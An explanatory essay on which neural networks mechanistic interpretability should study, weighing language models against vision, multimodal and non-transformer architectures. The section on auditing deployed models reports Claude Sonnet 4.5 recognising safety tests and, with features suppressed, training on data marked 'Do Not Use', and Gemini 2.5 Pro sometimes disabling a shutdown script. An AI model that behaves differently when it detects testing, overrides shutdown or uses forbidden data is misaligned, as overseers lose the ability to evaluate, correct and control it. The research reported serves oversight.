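# Which models should mechanistic interpretability study? Choosing among modalities and architectures

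## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and which models it has studied

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network takes in numbers that represent an image or a piece of text, then multiplies and adds them in layer after layer to produce an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good, so the developers don't know how the resulting network works.

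*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Behavioural testing, which only records outputs, and input attribution, which identifies the words or pixels that influenced an answer, do not meet this standard. Both leave out the steps between input and output, which can be unexpected. The paper gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and wrapping around as a person would, the network used a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves. Researchers recognised this only in retrospect.

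*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written with AI safety in mind, adds that two models can give the same outputs but compute them differently. One may use a robust method and the other a shortcut that fails in new settings, and tests alone won't tell them apart.

Explaining even one modest network in this way takes a great deal of labour, so researchers have to pick which networks to take apart.

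### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

For each input, every neuron in a layer produces one number, its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those numbers. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a family of neurons in one of its early layers that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

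A neuron does not always correspond to a single feature, though. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether cats and cars share some subtle property that might explain this, and found none. The neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a network much harder to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations at once.

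The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features than neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons' activations. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. If cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, their directions can overlap a little and later layers can still distinguish them. Researchers therefore now mostly look for features in directions rather than in single neurons.

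A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a car detector in one of its middle layers. Its incoming weights show that it draws on features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and features for wheels in the lower part. The window, wheel and car features and the weights between them form a circuit.

Reading weights suggests what a component does, but testing this requires an intervention. The most common is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run to see what it causes. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher stores the activations from the first run and, during the second, overwrites one activation with its stored counterpart, such as the output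 of layer 12 at the last word of the landmark's name. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried the information that determined the answer. Repeating this for every layer and every word maps where the information travels, but Barez and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can find a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same answer.

Sparse autoencoders address superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network, trained to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a few active features out of many. It works in two steps:

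- it computes a much longer list of feature activations, *f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero;
- it rebuilds the original from them, *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

In the standard version, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*fᵢ*. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises many features being active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. After training, each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one candidate feature.

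*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on two language models, Mamba and Pythia. The autoencoder for Mamba had 12,288 features, or 16 for every number in the activations it rewrote, and the one for Pythia had 32,768, or 64 for every number. At the word "bank" in a sentence about a loan, only a small share of those features would be active, and one of them might track finance. To work out what a feature tracks, researchers read the passages in which it is most active and propose a label, which is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour, so researchers still need interventions.

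### Modality and architecture

Networks differ in modality, which is the kind of data they take in or produce, such as text, images, video, sound or robot actions. They also differ in architecture, which is the kinds of layers they have and how information moves between them. The two are easy to confuse because for years image models were mostly convolutional and the best-known text models were transformers.

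A **convolutional image classifier** such as InceptionV1 takes a grid of pixels as input. Each layer slides small windows of weights, for example five by five, across the grid, so the same detector runs everywhere in the picture. Early layers respond to edges and curves, later ones respond to wheels or dog heads, and the last layer gives every possible label a score. Only the later layers combine information from opposite corners of the picture.

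A **transformer** language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then does two things. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position by itself. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. If *h*₀ is the vector at the start, then after *L* layers the total is

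*h_L* = *h*₀ + Σ (Attention*ₖ* + MLP*ₖ*), summed over layers *k* = 1 to *L*.

The final total at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. Because components simply add to this total, a researcher can measure how much each one contributed.

A **state space model**, of which Mamba is the best known, reads the tokens in order and carries information forward in a state of fixed size. At each token it updates the state by a rule of roughly the form *sₜ* = *A sₜ*₋₁ + *B xₜ* and computes its output from the new state. Unlike a transformer, which can attend directly to any earlier token, it can use only the information about earlier tokens that remains in the state. It also has no attention pattern for a researcher to inspect. Hybrid models combine attention layers with state space layers.

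A **mixture of experts** is usually a transformer in which a layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP. A router in the layer scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores, so most of the weights are unused for any given token. An explanation of such a model has to cover the router's choice as well as what the chosen experts compute.

A **diffusion model** generates an image from pure noise. At each of many steps, the network estimates the noise in the current image and a fixed rule subtracts part of that estimate, until a clean image is left. The computation therefore runs across steps as well as layers. The term "diffusion" refers to this method of generation, which can be used with different architectures. Some diffusion models are convolutional networks and others are transformers.

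A **vision-language model** takes images and text and usually answers in text. In the common design, an image encoder turns regions of the image into vectors, and a small connecting network converts those vectors into the format of the language model's tokens. The language model, normally a transformer, then processes them alongside the text.

The vision transformer shows most clearly why modality and architecture should be kept apart. It cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens, so it shares a language model's architecture but not its modality. Mamba works on text, as GPT models do, but has a different architecture. If a finding about a language transformer doesn't appear in InceptionV1, the data or the architecture could be responsible, because the two networks differ in both. Separating these explanations requires comparing pairs of models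 that differ in only one respect.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers studied the internals of both image and text networks before the field was called mechanistic interpretability. According to Barez and colleagues, work published in 2014 showed that early layers of the image classifier AlexNet detect edges, while deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. A year or two later, others inspected recurrent text networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

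The first sustained attempt to take apart a whole model was on InceptionV1. The plan was to go through the network neuron by neuron. Distill, the online journal that hosted the project from 2020, described the network as having around 10,000 neurons, a large number but one "that a group effort could attack", so feasibility had a good deal to do with the choice of model.

Images had another advantage, a technique called feature visualisation. The researcher starts from a random picture, calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would alter a chosen neuron's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The result shows what activates the neuron most. Olah and colleagues regard this as causal evidence, since everything in the final picture is there because it increased the neuron's activation. The method depends on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is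 possible with pixels but not with words.

Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors most thoroughly, listing seven lines of evidence about them. They made visualisations, collected the photographs that activated the neurons most, drew artificial curves, and rotated pictures to show that as one detector stopped firing, the next started. The remaining evidence came from the circuit. The curve detectors receive input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors one layer earlier, through five-by-five grids of weights. Between an early and a late detector of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the late neuron fires when small pieces of curve line up end to end. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one neuron to the next.

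If this account is right, a person should be able to set the weights by hand, without training the network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for a set of curve neurons, using the principles they had found in the original ones. They then showed both sets synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, and the handmade neurons responded approximately as the original ones did.

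That test is hard to pass by luck, and the result remains one of the field's most convincing demonstrations that trained weights can contain an algorithm a person can follow. But the comparison used artificial curves, and Olah and colleagues had already acknowledged that the natural detectors have many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and that some other rare stimulus might also activate them. Curve detection is also about as simple as any visual task, and explaining one family of early neurons falls far short of explaining why the network identifies a dog in a photograph as a particular breed.

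In March 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) took the same approach to CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to the same idea in very different forms. The best-known example is a neuron that fires for a photograph of a spider, an image of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. OpenAI reported that the majority of neurons in the version it studied were "readily interpretable" with just two established tools, feature visualisation and collections of the images that most activate each neuron.

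The researchers also found a neuron that responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and by activating it they could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Studying individual neurons did not explain everything CLIP could do. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of concepts that explained this. They suspected that CLIP represented the city as a direction or some more complicated structure.

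Interpretability tools developed for vision models also worked on CLIP, whose training included language as well as images. But the researchers examined the image half of the model, which in the version they studied was an enlarged ResNet-50, a convolutional network of a familiar design. The result therefore doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that the tools extend to multimodal models in general.

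Mechanistic interpretability turned to language models in December 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the first results of a new programme at the AI company Anthropic. Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, was a co-author. They began with their reasons for studying these models. Transformer language models were coming into wide use. As the models grew, so did the potential for unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour, and developers and users kept discovering new capabilities, some of them problematic, years after training had finished. Reverse engineering might explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of more powerful models not yet built. Vision models had the Distill project, but there was no comparable effort for transformers or language models.

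These are arguments from importance and neglect. Nobody claimed that language models would be easier to study, and at first they weren't. Elhage and colleagues wrote that details of the transformer design required a "pretty different" approach from the one that worked on InceptionV1. They started with toy models of at most two layers and left out the MLP blocks, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, had 96 layers, each with an MLP block.

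Toy models did yield a clean result, the induction head. Suppose the unusual name Petra Quill has occurred once in a text, and "Petra" now appears again. An attention head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it. At the second "Petra", a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to "Quill", the token that followed the first "Petra", and raises the probability of "Quill" as the next word. This mechanism needs two heads in sequence, which fits with Elhage and colleagues' observation that induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers. In these small models, induction heads could explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text at hand.

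From there the field grew mostly around transformers that process text. Researchers traced how a language model identifies which person in a sentence receives something, took apart small models that do arithmetic, and by mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues write that transformers are now the primary subject of study because they underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and because their modular parts and additive residual stream suit mechanistic analysis. So researchers first chose transformers for their importance and later also for their convenience, as they built a growing stock of tools that fit transformers best.

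### Three model families

In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research had concentrated on three model families: convolutional image models such as InceptionV1, BERT-type text transformers, and GPT-type text transformers. BERT-type models process a whole passage at once and learn to fill in blanked-out words, while GPT-type models process text from left to right and learn to predict the next token. The three families cover two modalities (images and text) and two architectures (convolutional networks and transformers), but only two of the four possible pairings.

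This is the judgement of a large group of specialists, not a count of papers, and researchers have begun to fill the gaps, for example by comparing Mamba with Pythia. But the field's main focus has not changed much. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still took transformers as their main subject and listed transfer beyond transformers among the open problems. Sharkey and colleagues thought this narrow focus mattered because future frontier models may use other architectures and will probably be multimodal by default. They also pointed out that researchers who study only transformers cannot tell which of their observations are specific to transformers.

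A doctoral student choosing a thesis, or a foundation with a few grants to give, therefore has to decide which models to prioritize. Spending a year on a diffusion model leaves less time for the kind of system that hundreds of millions of people consult, but studying one more language transformer may add little to what others will find anyway. How much the choice matters depends partly on the universality hypothesis, the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If it holds, researchers can learn something about other networks from work on almost any one of them.

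People who have considered which models to study tend to give one of three answers. Some would concentrate on language models, because these seem most likely to form the core of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Others would also study vision, multimodal and robot models now, before such systems are widespread and the available tools turn out to work only on text. Still others would study whatever is easiest to understand, even a network nobody would deploy, much as geneticists learned about heredity from fruit flies.

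## The case for concentrating on language models

Neel Nanda set out the case for language models in a post about image models, *200 COP in MI* (2023). The post is one instalment of his long list of "concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability" for newcomers to the field. Nanda had worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic and was then doing independent research. He was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023). He admired the work on InceptionV1 and CLIP, and wrote that it had helped convince him that reverse engineering a neural network was possible at all. But he doubted that more of it was the best use of a researcher's time.

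### Nanda's argument

Nanda's goal is to understand what goes on inside a human-level frontier model and to use that understanding to help align it, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The research matters mainly because it could help people understand and align transformative AI.
2. Language models are far more likely than image models to be a core part of transformative AI.
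3. Only some of what researchers learn from one kind of model carries over to the other.
4. So, other things being equal, an additional researcher should work on language models.

The case depends mostly on the forecast about transformative AI, because nothing else in it favours language over images. But it also depends on the claim about transfer, because if every lesson from InceptionV1 applied to GPT-style models, researchers could study either. Nanda thinks some insights carry over, and gives reasons why others might not. InceptionV1 takes continuous input instead of discrete tokens, has no attention heads or residual stream, and classifies images instead of generating text.

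A little algebra shows how the two claims interact. Suppose language models become the core of transformative AI with probability *p* and image models with probability *q*, and a study of one kind is worth a fraction *r* as much if the other kind wins out. A language study is then worth *p* + *rq* and an image study *q* + *rp*. The difference is

(1 − *r*)(*p* − *q*).

With invented values of 0.8 for *p* and 0.1 for *q*, the language study is worth 0.85 and the image study 0.5 if half of each lesson carries over. If nine-tenths carries over, the values are 0.89 and 0.82. An image study from which researchers learned 10% more, perhaps because so few people had tried one, would then be worth more than the language study.

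Nanda hedges a good deal. He wants the field to have a diverse portfolio, expects transformative AI to have significant multimodal components, and encourages readers drawn to image circuits to study them, since curiosity often produces the best research. He also calls speculation about which architectures or modalities will matter for human-level AI "hard and very suspect". His argument needs only the modest premise that a system that writes code and follows instructions is a better candidate for the core of transformative AI than one that sorts photographs into a fixed set of categories. One can accept that premise with no idea what transformative AI will look like. Nanda is also less confident about transformers than about language models, so his argument supports studying language models of any architecture more than it supports studying transformers.

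The image work that excites him most would test the claim about transfer. He asks how much effort would be wasted if developers abandoned the transformer, and whether interpreting one model makes the next much easier to interpret.

### Auditing a deployed model

Since 2023 the argument has depended less on forecasts. Companies now give language models tools and let them act on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, describes a "large language model" and reports tests of its coding, agentic and computer-use abilities. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said real examples of long-hypothesised safety problems were starting to appear, and that he wanted interpretability researchers to investigate them and say whether people should worry.

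Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from the same month, describes one such investigation. Before release, the company's researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of payments it had received. It took no misaligned action in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The researchers needed to know whether it would also behave well outside a test, and they couldn't determine that from its outputs.

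The researchers began by looking for changes inside the model over the last phase of training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of an earlier version of the model, confirmed that it still worked on later versions, and ranked features by how much their activity on these scenarios had grown. The top-ranked feature responds to fake or suspicious content. They had measured activity only on the text of the scenarios, so the model's own remarks about testing could not explain the increase.

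Next they suppressed ten features that seemed related to tests or fiction, one at a time. They did the same with four directions, which they found more simply by subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on another. One pair of sentences was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Suppressing any of the fourteen features made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most, though for most the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength. The model mentioned testing somewhat less but took no misaligned actions.

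In a separate set of longer simulations, one scenario gave the model a competitive task and a set of user data marked "Do Not Use". The model normally left the data out, but with the fake-content feature suppressed, it trained on the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy.

Anthropic concluded that it might systematically underrate the model's risk if it relied on tests that the model could recognise. The news site Transformer pointed out that the audit didn't reveal a secretly malicious model, because Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as earlier Claude models even with these features suppressed. The evidence also has weaknesses. The researchers chose how strongly to suppress the features by trial and error, the features only weakly predicted which individual runs would go wrong, and Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism. Still, interpretability uncovered a problem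 with a commercial model's safety tests before its release. Nobody could have run this experiment on InceptionV1, which has no comparable behaviour to explain.

### Choosing the problem before the method

Nanda's team used this audit as its leading example when it changed direction in late 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks because progress had been disappointing and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, at about the same time.

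Under the new approach, researchers start with a goal that would help artificial general intelligence go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. They then find a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal, and try the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind notes that the best method in the Sonnet 4.5 audit was a direction from a single pair of prompts, despite all the work the field had put into sparse autoencoders.

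The team's own investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't require looking inside the model. While solving maths problems at a computer terminal, the model learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and suspected that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown had priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it complied every time.

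This approach supports studying frontier language models without requiring a forecast of what transformative AI will look like decades from now. Google DeepMind's researchers want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give special weight to the possibility that general AI arrives in two to five years. On that timescale, today's best models are the closest available proxies for the systems they worry about. They also point out that scheming, awareness of evaluations and other behaviours they want to study have appeared only as models became more capable. They hold work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because researchers can too easily spend months on quirks that won't generalise.

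How much this strengthens the case for language models depends on the researcher's goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a personal post, objects that understanding a model and improving a safety metric are different aims, and that pursuing the metric tends to crowd out understanding. A researcher who mainly wants to know how networks compute has less reason to work with a large, messy frontier model. Google DeepMind would still want that researcher to test any insight objectively, but accepts that its reasoning about impact would then matter less.

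Pragmatic interpretability favours language models because they show the troubling behaviour now. If a robot controller began to hide its mistakes, there would be the same reason to study it. The approach also values neglected settings, where discoveries come more easily. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing pragmatic interpretability. That is few people for the number of frontier models and problems, though probably many more than work on some other kinds of network.

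### Reading activations as words

Language models also have a technical advantage. A language model turns its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers can apply the same conversion to vectors from the middle of the network to get a readable list of words.

The simplest version is the logit lens. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The method has four steps:

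1. Run the model on a prompt and save the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Call this vector *h*.
2. Normalise *h*, as the model does with its final vector.
3. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix *W_U*, the fixed table of weights that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits.
4. Convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, and sort the tokens from most to least probable.

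The readout is softmax(*W_U* norm(*h*)), which is what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. This makes some sense because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector near the end already contains most of the final sum. The logit lens works badly in early layers, where the predicted tokens are gibberish, because it relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every layer, and early in the network it often doesn't.

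Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what the later layers do. Suppose a researcher nudges one number in the vector at layer *ℓ*. Every number in the final vectors, at that token and all later ones, may shift a little in response. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. For a single prompt, it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the use it is making of the concept at that moment, so Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and a thousand prompts:

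*J_ℓ* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h_ℓ*.

The Jacobian lens computes softmax(*W_U* norm(*J_ℓ h_ℓ*)). If *J_ℓ* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this becomes the logit lens. The highest-ranked words are those that the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to output now or later. They aren't necessarily the words the model is about to output.

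In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". It gave the next piece of "crookedly" only in the last few layers.

They also checked that the model uses what these readouts show. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". For a stricter test, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most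 likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

The lens has been useful in audits too. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model they knew tended to write malicious code, and found "secretly" and "trick" among the readouts. In safety tests of ordinary Claude models, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations exposed hidden harmful tendencies. This agrees with the earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5, which used different methods.

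A list of words is much easier to check than thousands of unlabelled features, but it covers only part of the computation. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, highlight an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readable part. The model then identified the passage as French but kept writing in Spanish, so something outside the part they changed was keeping its output in Spanish. The lens also gives noisy results in roughly the first third of the network and has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token. Even when it returns a familiar word, that word can mislead the reader.

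A model has this advantage because it outputs text, whatever kind of input it takes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a picture of a face and a raw protein sequence, and in each case the lens showed relevant words. A vision-language model that answers in text therefore has the same advantage. InceptionV1's only vocabulary is the names of its categories, and a network that outputs pixels or motor commands has no vocabulary.

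### Accumulated tools

Each study of a language model makes the next one easier. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting activations, mainly for GPT-2-style models, and thought that adapting it to image models would take some work. Researchers can also reuse trained sparse autoencoders, as Anthropic did across several versions of Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can check results on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The commentary published with Anthropic's Jacobian lens included Nanda's replication of some findings on one such model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* later worked through a small example on another.

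Some of this work also benefits other architectures. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads in transformers with leading to better state space models.

For a student with six months and a question they could study in many models, these savings may be reason enough to choose a language model. But they are much weaker evidence about which models most deserve study. In 2021 the same reasoning would have favoured vision models, because researchers already had Lucid, a library for feature visualisation, and Microscope, a website with a visualisation for every neuron in a range of vision models. Elhage and colleagues moved to language models anyway, and the tools for studying them came afterwards. By 2023 Nanda was telling newcomers not to bother learning the old software that Lucid ran on.

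A large stock of tools can also result from many people choosing the same approach, whether or not it was a good choice. A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and now thinks this was a tactical mistake. The team had expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders did help find things nobody had thought to look for, but the team doesn't think they were useful enough to justify what the field had invested in them.

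In 2023, basic questions about image models were still unanswered. Nanda's list of open problems from that year includes whether activation patching works on InceptionV1 at all. A lack of image tools may therefore mean only that few people have tried to build them. A funder, unlike a student, can pay for the expensive first study and so make later ones cheaper.

Habit also affects which parts of a language model researchers examine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts images and uses screenshots to operate a computer. The alignment tests in its system card included no image inputs, and Anthropic listed this as one of the gaps it hoped to fill.

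## The case for extending the work to other modalities now

In 2024 Sonia Joseph, then at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, argued that interpretability researchers should not put off studying images and video. She had just released Prisma, a library that adapts Nanda's TransformerLens to vision transformers. Nanda collaborated on the post announcing it, which fits his wish for a diverse research portfolio.

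Joseph noted that developers were releasing Sora, which generates video, and Gemini and Claude 3, which accept images as well as text. She expected artificial general intelligence to be multimodal too. Language model interpretability already had conceptual foundations, many papers and a thriving community, while research on other modalities lagged behind. She concluded that building a field for those modalities was "crucial" for safety and alignment.

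The urgency depends on how long a field takes to build. As a rough guide, language model interpretability took about two and a half years to get from Elhage and colleagues' two-layer toy models to sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters, even with Chris Olah's years of earlier experience with InceptionV1. Interpretability researchers also don't know many of the people who build vision models. When Joseph later joined a video-generation team at Meta as a visiting researcher, she found that the company's AI lab had been doing its own version of interpretability for a while, but most people there were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability.

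### How far other modalities lag

The evidence that other modalities lag comes mostly from surveys and workshops rather than counts of papers. General workshops on mechanistic interpretability took place at the machine learning conferences ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a third for ICML in 2026 and reported that over 600 people attended the NeurIPS workshop.

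Vision researchers held their first workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. In a funding proposal, Manifund's *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, the organisers wrote that they knew of no earlier one at a vision conference, that the general interpretability workshops were mostly about language models, and that the community working on vision was smaller. Applicants for funding have a reason to stress neglect, but the programme of one day of talks and about 30 posters does suggest a modest community. The 2026 successor, CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work*, widened the subject from mechanistic analysis to the scientific study of vision models in general. That could mean that interest is growing, or that there was too little strictly mechanistic work to fill another workshop.

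In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) found that researchers knew substantially less about multimodal models than about language models. They covered CLIP-like models, text-to-image diffusion models, and vision-language models, none of which produces robot actions. They left out unified models, which both interpret and generate images, because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them. Even in the families they covered, extracting the full circuit for a task was still an open problem.

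Researchers who look beyond text mostly study images. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of work on explaining multimodal models, found that language was the most common single modality, followed by vision. But the review covers all kinds of explanation methods and counts vision-language studies under both modalities, so it is weak evidence about mechanistic work.

Sound gets less attention. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) notes that an earlier study of how models handle audio used only recordings of text read aloud, in which the sound adds little to the words. It instead studies sound symbolism, where the sound of a word suggests its meaning. For example, most people match the invented word "bouba" to a round shape and "kiki" to a spiky one.

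The imbalance remains despite these efforts. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, write that researchers developed and tested these methods mostly on transformer language models. Their survey is mainly about transformers, so this finding is to be expected, but they also looked for work on other models and describe it as initial.

The workshop's organisers thought the field concentrated on language because language research had closer ties to safety and because companies commonly deal with safety concerns when they produce large language models. If they were right, the imbalance exists partly for the reason Nanda gives, which is that the known risks have been in language models. The fact that few people study a modality is a reason to study it only if there is something important to find out.

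### Three separate claims

Joseph's argument combines three claims that people often run together:

1. Future AI systems will handle images, video and physical actions as well as text.
2. Researchers will need separate work to understand the parts of those systems that do so.
3. They must start that work before they have succeeded with language models.

Hardly anyone disputes that future systems will be multimodal. Nanda expects this, as do Sharkey and colleagues, and the leading language models already accept images. But a multimodal system may not need a new kind of interpretability. If it converts a picture into vectors that its language model processes much like words, tools built for words may work on most of the computation.

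Lin and colleagues found that researchers could extend methods from language models to multimodal ones with moderate adjustments, particularly when they treated visual and textual inputs alike. They also found that other problems, such as describing in understandable terms what a visual embedding represents, called for new methods. Joseph began with vision transformers because so many language techniques carry over to them, and she expected diffusion models to require a bigger conceptual leap.

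How much carries over also determines whether the work has to start now. Suppose researchers need *L* years to make interpretability work on language models, and would need *D* years for another modality if they started from nothing. Let *c* be the share of the work on the other modality that they can take over from language. If they wait until they have finished with language, they will be ready for both after

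*L* + (1 − *c*)*D* years.

If a separate team starts today and borrows nothing, both will be ready after *L* or *D* years, whichever is longer. With an invented value of five years for both *L* and *D*, waiting adds one year if four-fifths of the work carries over and four years if only one-fifth does. Someone who thinks vision needs its own foundations therefore has a much stronger reason to begin now than someone who expects to adapt existing tools.

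This ignores the important fact that moving people from language to vision slows down the language work, so *L* grows. It also assumes that the language work will eventually succeed, which Joseph's main critic was unwilling to assume.

### What one family of models can hide

Sharkey and colleagues give a reason to study models other than transformers that doesn't depend on what future systems will be like. Most researchers study transformers, so they cannot tell which of their observations are specific to transformers, and they may be missing insights that only a comparison would reveal.

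The difficulty is one of evidence. Say researchers find the same circuit in 20 transformer language models. It might be something that any network learns when it predicts text, or it might depend on attention heads. Bayes' rule gives the effect of one more observation on the odds between these explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | general) / P(observation | transformers only).

Both explanations predict that the next transformer will have the circuit, so the ratio is close to one and finding it there hardly changes the odds. Testing a state space model is more informative. If such a model has a 90% chance of containing the circuit under the general explanation and a 10% chance under the other (again, invented numbers), finding it multiplies the odds by nine.

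Methods can also rely on assumptions that hold only for some architectures. Barez and colleagues point out that many studies treat the next token as the sign of how a model will behave, for example whether it answers "yes" or "no" to a malicious request. Diffusion-based language models fill in several positions at once, so there may be no single next token to measure. A researcher who had worked only on GPT-type models would have little reason to notice how much the method depended on having one.

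Even within a family, studying only one model can mislead. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examined how networks learn group operations, a class of mathematical rules that includes clock arithmetic. The researchers saw all the mechanisms that networks used for a single behaviour only after studying many more models. They recommended checking any explanation of a behaviour in many models, and thought this might one day matter for audits.

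The same paper also gives a reason to stay with language models. According to the paper, if networks don't converge on similar solutions, the field may be wasting substantial effort on small models, and should either interpret the models it cares about or build tools to automate interpretation. A researcher who thinks only language models matter would have less reason to study a vision model in that case, because its circuits would reveal little about language models.

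Sharkey and colleagues' argument also supports less than Joseph wanted. It is mainly about architecture, and researchers can test whether a result holds across architectures without using images, by comparing a transformer with Mamba on the same text. The same reasoning applies to modality, where they would compare a language transformer with a vision transformer. But a handful of well-chosen comparisons is enough to find out whether a result is general, and researchers can make them without building a second field with its own community and conferences.

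### The fusion objection

A commenter on Joseph's post thought it odd to call other modalities crucial when mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful on any task in any domain. The commenter compared this to fusion power. If fusion works, people will need to build plants in many countries. But it would be strange to conclude that researchers must also study how to build them outside the United States, because the obstacle is getting fusion to work at all.

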